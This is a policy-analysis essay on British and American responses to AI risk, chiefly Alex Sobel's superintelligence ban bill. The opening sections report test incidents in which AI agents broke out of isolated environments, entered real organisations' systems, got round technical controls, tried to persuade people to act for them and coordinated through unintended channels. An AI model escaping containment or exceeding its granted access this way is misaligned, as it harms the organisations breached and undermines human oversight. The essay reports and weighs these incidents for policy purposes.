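In late July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that OpenAI later acknowledged the models had got into four other services. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. Mondaq (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside evaluator that left the test environments connected to the internet, not to a deliberate escape. Meta and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported similar accidents.

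On 7 September the minister for AI gave the official account in a written statement to Parliament, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026). In each case, he said, people had given an AI agent a task and left it to work for hours or days. Some agents got round technical controls, and some tried to persuade real people to act for them. In one case, hundreds of agents coordinated over several days through channels that nobody had meant them to have.

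Narayan also gave reasons for calm. All these incidents began in testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately reduced. Some tasks were impossible as set. Operators had told some models they were in a simulation, and those models kept acting as if this were true after they reached the real internet. He said existing security practices and thorough monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented the incidents.

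He was probably right, but this is less comforting than it sounds, because three leading AI companies and the government's own experts had not taken these precautions. The organisations whose systems the agents entered had all met their countries' cyber security standards.

The incidents are mixed evidence about existential risk. According to the argument from instrumental convergence, a system with an ordinary task will seek access nobody gave it if that helps it complete the task, which is roughly what happened. Uuk and colleagues reviewed the evidence on loss of control and found no study that was a strong guide to real deployment, whereas in these incidents agents actually entered other people's systems. But breaking into a company's servers falls far short of disempowering humanity, and a model that mistakes the internet for a simulation is a poor example of a model that schemes.

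Another case emerged on 24 September, too late to be included in Narayan's statement. Anthony Albanese, the Australian Prime Minister, called it "obviously unacceptable" that an OpenAI agent had hacked the website of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, in June. The agent had opened non-public files, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*.

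### Warnings from inside Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in the same week that Sobel introduced his bill. Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* quotes Coxon as writing that the developers of AI "believe it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Coxon also accused the companies of "gambling with our lives".

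Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning Anthropic's models and did not resign, posted that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Mondaq reported that he put the chance at more than 10 per cent within the next decade. This is a personal judgement, and other specialists would give a far lower number. It also differs from the view of the Lords committee, which in 2024 thought an existential catastrophe within a decade highly unlikely.

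On 12 September, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on the industry to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI also called for "pacing". In a second essay in November, Amodei proposed principles for legislation. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists them as risk assessments, testing and audits, independent evaluators, and measures to manage the speed of development.

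Wendy Hall had told MPs in April that such warnings were partly marketing. That explanation fits Coxon badly, since he gave up his job. Rules that slow every company down also protect whichever is ahead, so it fits Amodei better. But a company trying to sell more of its product would be unlikely to say that the product might kill people who buy it.

These warnings got the bill much more attention than private members' bills usually receive, but they did not produce it. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) reported that ControlAI had released the text on 7 September. Sobel had already argued in PoliticsHome that summer for treating superintelligence as a national security threat.

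### What the bill would do

ControlAI explains in its *UK ASI Draft Bill* that it wrote the bill with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. Sobel introduced the bill under the ten minute rule, and such bills very rarely become law. In his speech he told MPs that "this is the least powerful or autonomous that AI systems will ever be".

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as an AI system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition does not refer to the system's intelligence, whereas the American bill that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar proposed later that month relies partly on a comparison with human cognitive performance.

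ControlAI's definition has some advantages. Ministers had told the Lords in January that people were still debating what superintelligence was and whether anyone could achieve it, but a court applying the definition could ignore that debate. The definition would also cover a swarm of fairly ordinary agents that were dangerous together, and exclude a brilliant system that could only predict protein structures.

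The bill refers throughout to the security of the United Kingdom and never mentions extinction. It gives the main powers to the Home Secretary, who normally deals with terrorism and crime. ControlAI has used the language of national security to propose the prohibition and treaty that follow from warnings of extinction. This is sensible politics, because ministers are used to discussing threats to the state, and some would be embarrassed to discuss the end of humanity.

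Most of the text deals with "precursors", the things a developer would need on the way to superintelligence.

| Precursor | What it includes | What the bill would do |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing power designed for AI | Make designated suppliers record who uses it and for what, and make all suppliers report suspected offences |
| Skills | Hacking, harmful manipulation, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology, all without meaningful human direction | Make developers take precautions against improving these skills, such as filtering training data |
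| Accelerants | AI that does a substantial share of AI research without a person approving each main stage | Ban it |

Under the bill, someone who intentionally or recklessly developed superintelligence could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and the court would normally have to order the destruction of the models involved. Neither good intentions nor compliance with a voluntary code would be a defence.

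The government would also have to seek an international agreement to prohibit superintelligence, hold a meeting of ministers on the subject every six months and report to Parliament each year. It would need a plan for responding if anyone built superintelligence anywhere in the world, and would have to rehearse it twice a year.

### Who would decide?

The definition describes a finished system, so nobody can apply it directly to one that has not been built yet. Testing a finished system would also be risky, because any system that met the definition could defeat the army.

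ControlAI proposes moving the decision to an earlier stage. The Home Secretary would make regulations on the precursor skills, after explaining to Parliament how each might lead to disaster and why the precautions went no further than necessary. Developers would then have to judge whether their next model would be materially better at any of these skills. An improvement would count as "material" if an expert in evaluating AI would call it meaningful. Inspectors could test a model without letting the company watch, and the Home Secretary could suspend the work. In a prosecution for recklessness, the court would presume a substantial risk if a precursor skill had materially improved.

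So the developer would decide first, then the Home Secretary and finally a court, and all three would mostly be judging precursors.

This makes the ban far wider in practice than the definition of superintelligence. Under the draft, work designed to improve a precursor skill counts as helping to develop superintelligence and carries the same maximum sentence. A British company that trained a model to break into computer systems on its own, so that their owners could fix the flaws, would apparently commit an offence. A company whose agents learned to run a profitable business might also commit one, because that is a way of acquiring money. On a literal reading, the ban could even cover an AI system that got better at designing cars, because the list of dangerous technology includes vehicles "capable of causing physical harm". The Home Secretary's regulations might clarify some of these cases,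 but they could not change the offence itself.

Supporters could reply that a ban on the last step alone would be useless, because the police cannot enforce a law against a system that can already overpower them. This is a good argument for controlling precursors, but it means the bill would stop a lot of what leading developers do now. Miotti, who founded ControlAI, writes that the ban is "not about AI in general", which is true of its purpose but much less true of its effects.

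The lower boundary of the definition is also unclear. In late November a cyberattack forced the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) to take some services offline, and Burnham said that AI tools had enabled it. A system that could do the same without human direction could make part of the government ineffective for a while. Lawyers could dispute for years whether that would amount to "serious damage" to national security.

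Sobel's bill also has no provision for lifting the ban once somebody works out how to control superintelligence, so Parliament would have to pass another law. It defines superintelligence by what a system could do, so the ban would cover even a safe one. The signatories of the October 2025 statement and Lord Goldsmith had wanted a prohibition only until certain conditions were met.

### The case for the ban

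The main argument for the bill is that wrongly failing to ban superintelligence would be worse than wrongly banning it. An unnecessary ban would lose Britain some growth and perhaps some medical discoveries until Parliament reversed it, but if Parliament fails to pass a necessary ban, there may be nobody left to correct the error. People working on these systems give probabilities of disaster that no regulator would accept for an aeroplane. AISI told the Prime Minister in November that current safety techniques had "significant limitations", and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems. It seems reasonable to ask those who want to build such systems to produce that evidence first.

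Miotti argues that slowing down would not reduce the danger, because the companies would still build superintelligence. This is a little unfair, since researchers could use the extra time to work on safety. But nobody knows how much time they need, and companies that set their own pace can speed up again when a rival does. Voluntary arrangements have already proved fragile. Mondaq reports that Anthropic chose not to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. In February, Narayan had cited the institute's excellent access to unreleased models as a reason not to put it on a statutory footing.

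Britain cannot prevent superintelligence alone, but banning it at home would put the country in a better position to ask others to do the same. Britain also has unusual influence for its size, because Google DeepMind is based in London and AISI is one of the best bodies of its kind. Miotti wants a coalition of strong countries, rather than a global regulator, to ban superintelligence, verify one another's compliance and use Western control of advanced chips to stop everyone else from developing it. Governments could start doing this with the technology they already have.

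### The case against it

The bill's offences apply only when a substantial part of the work takes place in the UK, so OpenAI and Anthropic could continue in California, Chinese companies could continue in China, and DeepMind could move its research abroad. If it did, Britain would lose the people who know most about testing these systems, and the chance of a catastrophe would hardly change. The American and Chinese governments, which matter most, have shown little interest in following Britain's example. China's foreign ministry responded to Amodei's essay by complaining of "fearmongering", according to Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026), and President Trump told the United Nations that America rejected any "globalist scheme to control AI".

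The ban could also make the country less safe in the meantime. Burnham said organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Defenders need models that are good at finding weaknesses before attackers find them, and the bill would discourage British developers from building such models. Its prohibitions also bind the Crown, so they would restrict the government's defensive work, while attackers abroad would ignore them.

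The evidence is also open to question. Hubinger's 10 per cent is an informed guess, and the summer's incidents happened in tests that ordinary security measures would probably have contained. Life imprisonment is a severe penalty for an offence that depends on a phrase as loose as "material improvement". Cautious researchers would avoid whole areas of work, including some that would have saved lives. Parliament could instead require tests before release, prompt reports of incidents and the withdrawal of dangerous models. These rules would address problems that people can already identify, and Parliament could still pass a ban later.

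Much of the disagreement is about whether acting later would be soon enough. If AI becomes dangerous in stages, with more incidents like this summer's, governments can tighten narrow rules as they learn. If AI that does AI research improves itself very quickly, they may not have time to. AISI calls this "highly uncertain". An opponent of the criminal offences could still support the part of the bill about a treaty, which imposes little burden and addresses the objection that Britain would be acting alone.

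### The letters and the refusal

On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham supporting the bill. They included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). They came from several parties and ranged from John McDonnell on the Labour left to Goldsmith, a former Conservative minister. The signatories also asked Burnham to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to build "a coalition of the willing".

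Sobel had counted more than 125 parliamentarians who supported ControlAI's broader campaign that summer. Fewer signed the letter, perhaps because some preferred "binding regulations" to a criminal ban, or just because they were slow to reply.

Darren Jones, another Labour MP, wrote an open letter to the Prime Minister and the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, urging the United Nations to intervene in the "unsafe development of super intelligence". He argued that governments must step in whether or not the warnings were genuine. His argument is a good answer to Hall's complaint about companies that raise false alarms, because a government that cannot tell a sincere warning from a sales pitch needs its own way of finding out.

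The government had decided its position before either letter. On 8 September, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers would not support the bill but were exploring narrower measures on national security. Ministers told journalists that a ban was not the right approach.

Narayan's statement the day before best shows what they preferred. He promised £115 million for work on AI and biosecurity and for a team to respond to incidents involving AI agents. He also said he would consider whether cyber security rules needed clearer protections for autonomous systems. He accepted that there could be a "significant risk to public safety and national security" if AI advanced faster than the means of controlling it, and said that no country could deal with this alone. But almost everything he announced would help organisations defend themselves against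 AI or use it safely, and he proposed no new legal duty for the companies that develop it.

### The emergency shutdown power

Some peers tried a more modest approach, proposing amendments to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. These would let a minister, as a last resort, order the shutdown of an AI system or data centre that posed a catastrophic risk to essential infrastructure, national security or human life. The amendments had a large practical advantage over Sobel's bill because the government wanted the rest of the legislation to pass.

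The government rejected the idea. According to Mondaq, the Cabinet Office told BBC News that Britain could not "simply turn AI off" and that blocking access would not stop people elsewhere from developing or misusing these systems.

Both points are true, but they are weak objections to a power of last resort. A minister who could shut down a British data centre would have some means of dealing with a dangerous system running there, even if other systems kept running abroad. A stronger objection would have been that hospitals and banks may depend on the same data centre, which is a reason to write the power carefully. Another would have been that a very capable system might have copied itself elsewhere before the shutdown, which is a reason to use the power early.

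### The bill's position now

The Commons was due to hold the bill's second reading, its first full debate, on Friday 13 November, but it seems that no debate took place. Six days later Ben Lake, an MP for the Welsh nationalist party Plaid Cymru, led a debate on regulating advanced AI. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) described it as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber. This description would have been wrong if MPs had debated Sobel's bill the week before.

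Before his own debate, Lake said he would ask the government to restrict "runaway machine intelligence", introduce binding rules for the most powerful systems and lead international negotiations. A debate of this kind cannot change the law.

In early December the bill had not become law and had no government support. Mondaq does not expect the next King's Speech, in which the government sets out its new legislation, before late 2027. Sobel therefore has about a year to try again, on the few Fridays set aside for private members' bills. The wait for a King's Speech also makes the AI law Labour promised in 2024 less likely to arrive soon.

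### Burnham's change of mind

When Burnham was about to become Prime Minister, he and his team did not see AI as a priority in itself, Manthorpe found in *Andy Burnham’s AI Question*. Burnham has since admitted that he "had to be persuaded" to appoint an AI minister to the Cabinet and said he was now extremely relieved that he did, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. In September he promised to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda.

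The larger shift came after the attack on the DWP and a letter of 29 November from AISI's directors, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The next day, Burnham read parts of it to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the select committee chairs. The directors wrote that companies were already using AI to build their next models. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it.

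Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, gives the four principles that Burnham set out in response:

1. People should be able to control AI at every level, and to tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
2. Developers should tell governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, perhaps from inside the companies.
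4. AI should benefit people, and its makers should keep it away from those who would misuse it.

He wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" based on these. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* adds that he will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, and that AISI will publish proposed international standards. The announcement warns of AI that people cannot control but, like Sobel's bill, does not mention extinction. In 2023 Rishi Sunak read out the statement on extinction, but his proposals did not go as far.

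Taken literally, the first principle implies something close to Sobel's ban. If humans must always remain in control, and AISI has no reliable evidence that anyone can control much more capable systems, then nobody should build those systems yet. Burnham did not draw that conclusion. In his plan, he assumes that development will continue, with better information and more inspectors.

Liam Byrne, a Labour MP whose committee had recently published its own report on AI safety, asked whether the companies would go along with this. He pointed out that Anthropic had just redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about its safety work. Burnham replied that people in the industry had told him they were worried too, and that "intervention is needed". But Downing Street has only asked developers to be transparent and has announced no penalty for those that refuse.

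The timetable is another weakness. G20 leaders will not meet in Manchester until 27 November 2027, and Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait that long, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* reports that Narayan's more immediate advice to the public that week was to open a second bank account in case the first was attacked.

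## 2024 to 2026: responses in Washington and other capitals

Opponents of Alex Sobel's bill pointed out that American companies could keep building superintelligence in California. Two years earlier, in August 2024, the state's legislature had passed SB 1047, a bill to regulate such companies and prevent catastrophes caused by AI, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

### Newsom's veto

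Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill to cover models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to create protocols for preventing catastrophes, send their safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to turn their models off, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The attorney general could have held developers liable for harm or for an imminent threat to public safety. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk supported the bill, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it.

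In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", but objected to the bill on three grounds. First, it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. Second, it applied regardless of whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. Third, he did not think it was based on an empirical analysis of how AI was developing.

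The first objection is fair, because training cost is only a rough guide to what a model can do, but it is a reason to cover more models, and the veto left the state covering none. Newsom's second objection resembles the British ministers' case for regulating AI where people use it, and has the same weakness. His third is hard to reconcile with his refusal to wait for a catastrophe, unless laboratory tests count as evidence, and the bill would have encouraged companies to run more of those.

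Newsom also reminded the legislature that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, and that in the previous 30 days he had signed more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks". Those bills dealt with near-term harms such as deepfakes. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder bill of Wiener's on catastrophic risks. It requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing those risks and to report serious incidents. Viscount Colville later asked British ministers about this law.

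### Two refusals in Paris

At the Paris AI Action Summit on 11 February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety (Vance, 2025, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*). He said nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025), but added that safety concerns did not all "go out the window" (Hodges, 2025, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*).

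Vance argued that heavy regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off and would unfairly help the companies already in the lead. Andreessen Horowitz had raised the same worry about regulatory capture with the Lords. Vance also promised that AI would never replace human beings, and said that AI executives who talked about replacing workers had missed the point. He did not mention the risk of losing control of AI in the first half of the speech.

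The French hosts had already moved away from the subject of the Bletchley summit. They hoped the Paris summit would bring investment to Europe's AI companies, according to the Associated Press' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025), and President Emmanuel Macron advertised France's nuclear electricity with the slogan "plug, baby, plug".

Vance refused to sign the summit's final statement, Deseret News (2025) reported. Britain also refused, but for nearly the opposite reason. Its government said the text did not explain clearly enough how global governance would work in practice and did not deal adequately with national security. About 60 countries signed, including China. The statement was not binding, so neither refusal changed companies' obligations. But the refusals left the two governments that had done most to test advanced models outside the main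 international agreement on AI.

### Congress

Some members of Congress wanted to do more than the White House, while others wanted to stop the states from acting. In 2025 House Republicans passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. That November Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told President Trump in the Oval Office that a patchwork of state laws could make America lose the AI race. David Sacks, the White House's AI "czar", made the same case, according to Hindustan Times' *The Silicon Valley Campaign to Win Trump Over on AI Regulation*. Trump signed an executive order against such laws in December. Steve Bannon, his former strategist, had called the idea of blocking state laws "AI Amnesty", and the Republican senator Josh Hawley had also opposed it.

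Hawley had already proposed something very different with Richard Blumenthal, his Democratic partner in the Senate hearings of 2023. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to a testing programme at the Department of Energy. A company that released a model without doing so would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. Officials would test for loss of control as well as use by hostile states or terrorists. They would also give Congress options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalisation.

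Unlike the senators' 2023 bill on lawsuits, this one would apply before any harm happened. The choice of department made sense, since the Department of Energy runs the nuclear weapons laboratories and has experience with secret work on dangerous technology. But the officials would have to decide what counts as a pass, and there is little evidence to base that decision on. Congress has not enacted the bill.

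### Sanders on jobs and extinction

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, has described AI as a threat both to jobs and to human survival. In an interview with Gizmodo in the summer of 2025, he said that knowledgeable people feared humans would lose control of AI. That October, his staff on the Senate health, education and labour committee published a report estimating that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years, including 89 per cent of jobs in fast food, 64 per cent in accounting and 47 per cent in lorry driving.

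The staff got these figures by asking ChatGPT to assess occupations, a weaker method than Frey and Osborne's. The result, roughly three jobs in five, was much higher than their 35 per cent. Neither figure was a forecast of unemployment. The report's remedies included a 32-hour working week, a tax on robots and seats for workers on company boards, which would not necessarily make a country safer from superintelligence.

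Sanders then focused increasingly on the other danger. In November 2025 he discussed AI publicly with Hinton at Georgetown University, and in September 2026 he and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, proposed a bill to ban superintelligence and work towards an international ban. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, linked such bills in America and Britain to growing fears that powerful systems would escape human control. The ban has the opposite weakness to the jobs report, because it would still allow AI well short of superintelligence, which could put millions of people out of work.

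Sanders can combine the arguments about jobs and control more easily than most politicians. In both, he objects to a few very rich people deciding for everyone else, though the size of the loss differs. A labour committee was also a natural publisher for a report about work, while the agents that escaped that summer gave him a reason to talk about control. This explanation is an inference, but it is consistent with the fact that he never gave up the jobs argument.

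Warning of extinction also brought Sanders allies on the right. Miotti writes that Bannon had signed the October 2025 call for a prohibition, as had Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Susan Rice, national security adviser under Barack Obama. In September 2026 Sanders and Bannon planned a joint event to demand much stronger rules, according to The New Republic's *Transcript: Trump's Angry New Tirades on AI Wreck GOP Midterm Strategy*.

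The bill still has poor prospects. Unfinished bills die when a Congress ends, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January 2027. The Democrats will then control both houses, but they would need a two-thirds vote in each to override a presidential veto. In an August interview for ChinaTalk, *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment said he expected politicians in both parties to avoid the issue until the midterm elections and then conclude that they could not face another election having done nothing. That would make some law more likely, though probably a milder one than a ban.

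### What Trump said

On 14 September 2026, two days after Dario Amodei's essay, Trump wrote that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a "HOAX". He thought the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). The same day he phoned Huang, who was on stage at a conference and put him on speakerphone. "The robots will not be taking over," Trump told the audience, according to Financial Express' *'Fear plays into China's hands'* (2026).

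Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. He meant this as a reason to distrust Amodei and Sam Altman. It could also be a reason to believe them, since people rarely ask for rules that hurt them unless they are worried. Vance told reporters he found it a "bit weird" that the companies were "begging the government to regulate them". Miotti quotes his blunter advice: "if you're building Frankenstein, stop". But a company that stopped alone would lose to its rivals, which is why Altman asked the government for help with international coordination.

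Democrats saw a political opportunity. Rahm Emanuel, a former White House chief of staff, called Amodei's essay an admission that the country was driving down a dark road "with the headlights off", according to The Korea Times' *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (2026).

On 29 September Trump hosted the heads of most of the big AI companies for lunch and promised never to "stifle" the technology. The Korea Times' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026) reports that OpenAI had said the day before that it was delaying its latest model because its own researchers had safety concerns. The executives signed a voluntary accord to police themselves. Trump called it "morally binding", according to AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026).

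The same day, Trump signed an order that made "super intelligence" the government's term for all AI. This is awkward for people who want to ban superintelligence. Sanders can define the word in his bill, but voters who learned it from Trump may think the bill would ban chatbots.

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force". Its first purpose was to ensure that America "continues to lead the World" (Associated Press, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director Jay Clayton to Lead Federal AI Task*, 2026). Clayton, a lawyer with no background in technology, told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high".

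Trump took a softer tone in an interview for CBS's *60 Minutes*, recorded on 6 November, three days after the Republicans lost both houses of Congress. "I don't mind guardrails," he said, and he was willing to work on them with Democrats, so long as they did not put America in "a deep second position" behind China. A Reuters report, *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026), notes that he did not say how strict they should be. According to a Russian account of the interview, The Insider's *Трамп признал, что его депортационная политика оказалась слишком жесткой*, he still thought people exaggerated the risks.

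On 19 November Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. Reports of his next sentence differ. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*, which carries Bloomberg's text, quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation", while Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) and Anews' *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) have "globalist" instead of "robust".

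The difference matters because Trump could reject "globalist" regulation and still accept American guardrails, whereas rejecting "robust" regulation would take back most of what he told CBS. He probably said "globalist", since more outlets heard that word and he had used it about AI at the United Nations. But in both versions he goes on to refuse to allow "anything to control" the technology, which leaves little room for guardrails of any kind.

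### What his administration did

The Trump administration had meanwhile been tougher on AI companies than any British government has. In June Trump signed an order for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly did not create a licence. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and did not let them return until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of its next model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) regards the result as licensing in practice.

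The Commerce Department used export controls to do something close to turning AI off for 19 days. The Cabinet Office in London later objected to an emergency shutdown power on the ground that nobody could simply turn AI off. Export controls exist to keep technology away from foreign rivals, so the department was again treating AI as a national security matter, and it is unclear whether officials had considered loss of control at all. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026), the government would not say how the testing worked. Companies therefore cannot know what would lead the government to stop a model, and outsiders cannot judge whether the tests cover the right dangers.

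The task force may produce something firmer. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that it has 120 days to advise Trump on subjects including biosecurity, the water supply and standards for advanced models. It will also consider whether the law should require laboratories to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get round their safeguards, and it must examine the dangers of too much regulation. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, complained that it had no authority from Congress, so a later president could abolish it as easily as Trump revoked Joe Biden's order on AI.

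These acts are more consistent with Trump's speeches than they first appear. He objects to rules that would bind the industry in advance, but not to giving a company orders. In the posts where he called the danger a hoax, he also boasted that his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. He told CBS that the Justice Department had warned the head of a big AI company to "get ready to go to jail" (Freedom Bunker, *Trump Unloads On 60 Minutes*, 2026). He would not name the executive, so the story rests on his word.

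A threat of prison may well deter an executive who knowingly does wrong, but it would have done little about the summer's incidents, which nobody at the companies intended. The arrangement also depends on the President hearing about a problem in time and caring about it.

### Explaining the changes of tone

In September, NPR's White House correspondent, Emily Feng, gave several reasons for Trump's enthusiasm, including the influence of Huang and Sacks and the roughly $1 trillion of investment in data centres she expected that fiscal year (*With AI, what's more important for the U.S. — winning or safety?*, 2026). Critics have pointed to Trump's personal investments. His financial disclosures for 2026 show millions of dollars in purchases of technology shares, according to The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*.

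| Possible reason | What is documented | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry with China | Trump gives this reason himself, almost every time he speaks about AI | An explanation of why he also allowed sales of advanced chips to China |
| Voters | AI was a liability for Republicans before the midterms, and the "guardrails" remark came three days after their defeat | Any sign that Trump blamed AI for the defeat |
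| Advisers | Huang and Sacks lobbied him in 2025 and, AFP reports, were still advising him in October | Who, if anyone, argued for a softer tone |
| The economy | The scale of investment, and falls in share prices when people expected AI to slow down | Evidence that markets moved him towards guardrails |
| His own shares | The purchases | Evidence that they affected policy |

Rivalry with China is the best documented of these, but it was present throughout, so it cannot explain why he sounded different in November. The election could explain the change, and the timing is suggestive. Yet when CBS asked him about the defeat, he blamed the war with Iran, petrol prices and his own absence from the ballot (CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026)). He had also promised the task force well before voting began.

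Vesti.bg's *Тръмп е готов да работи с демократите по предпазни мерки* reports that the Nasdaq share index fell 5.5 per cent on 5 November, its worst day since April 2025, as investors worried that Democrats would regulate AI. The fall gave Trump a reason to reject guardrails, so his readiness to work with Democrats on them suggests that share prices were not his main concern.

Huang, one of the advisers, was no longer running Nvidia by 19 November. An alleged espionage scandal at the company had encouraged members of Congress who wanted tighter export controls. In Shenzhen, Trump took as hard a line on regulation as ever.

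On the simplest account, Trump's policy hardly changed. He wants America to stay ahead and wants to decide for himself when to intervene. But he stopped calling the danger a hoax, at least in his prepared remarks, and described it as something that needed managing. The defeat probably contributed to this shift, but nobody has documented a link.

### China

Trump said that only China was happy about the "conspiracy" against AI, but China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's essay as fearmongering. Within days, Washington and Beijing had both rejected the same warning. Beijing had its own reason to distrust Amodei, who has campaigned for years to keep advanced chips out of China.

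Chinese leaders do talk about controlling AI when they issue the warning themselves. In the summer of 2026, Xi Jinping said that AI must always stay under human control and supported laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, according to the Slovak news agency SITA's report *Trump odmieta medzinárodné regulácie AI. Bojí sa, že ohrozia jeho superinteligenciu* (2026). Xi's position is closer to the first of Andy Burnham's four principles than to anything Trump has said. Xi did not say what China would do if a Chinese company could not control its system, and "human control" in a one-party state may mean control by the party.

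Trump told CBS that China had no guardrails. This is wrong, because since 2023 Chinese companies have had to register chatbots with the authorities and pass a security assessment before offering them to the public. But those rules mostly govern what a chatbot may say, and would do little to stop a dangerous system inside a laboratory.

American officials argue that if the United States held back, China might promise to do the same and then use the time to overtake it. This argument is hard to answer without a way to verify promises. Feng questions its premise because Chinese planning documents emphasise applying AI quickly, and because it is not in China's interest to build a model that might destroy humanity. Michael Cohen had made a similar point to British MPs with his story of the button on Mars.

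The United States and China have agreed on one modest step, a channel for urgent incidents involving AI, which they decided to set up during Xi's visit to Washington in September. It could stop each side from mistaking a runaway agent for an attack by the other, which is a real danger after the summer's incidents. But the channel is for use after something has gone wrong, and Trump, speaking of further cooperation, asked why he would "want to do anything" when America was ahead.

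### Australia and Canada

An Australian Senate committee chaired by the Labor senator Tony Sheldon examined AI in 2024. Groups concerned with AI safety, including the charity Good Ancestors, warned the senators about catastrophic risks and asked for a national AI safety institute. The committee made 13 recommendations in its November 2024 report but did not recommend a safety institute. The first recommendation was a law covering high-risk uses of AI across the whole economy, and another would have automatically classed general-purpose systems, such as large language models, as high-risk. Most of the others concerned workers' rights, payment for artists whose work had trained the models, and automated decisions by government.

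The recommendation on general-purpose models mattered because it would have applied to developers as well as to the hospitals and employers using their products. The government did not follow it. In late 2025 ministers dropped their plan for the separate law on mandatory guardrails that the committee had wanted. They instead announced a safety institute, which campaigners had wanted but the committee had not recommended.

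In Canada, Bengio, one of the country's most famous scientists, gave the House of Commons industry committee much the same forecast in February 2024 as he had given American senators the summer before. He urged the MPs to pass a law at once, even an imperfect one, and to start with a register of the most capable systems. The committee was studying a government bill that dealt mainly with "high-impact" uses of AI, such as decisions about employment, although ministers had proposed adding general-purpose systems.

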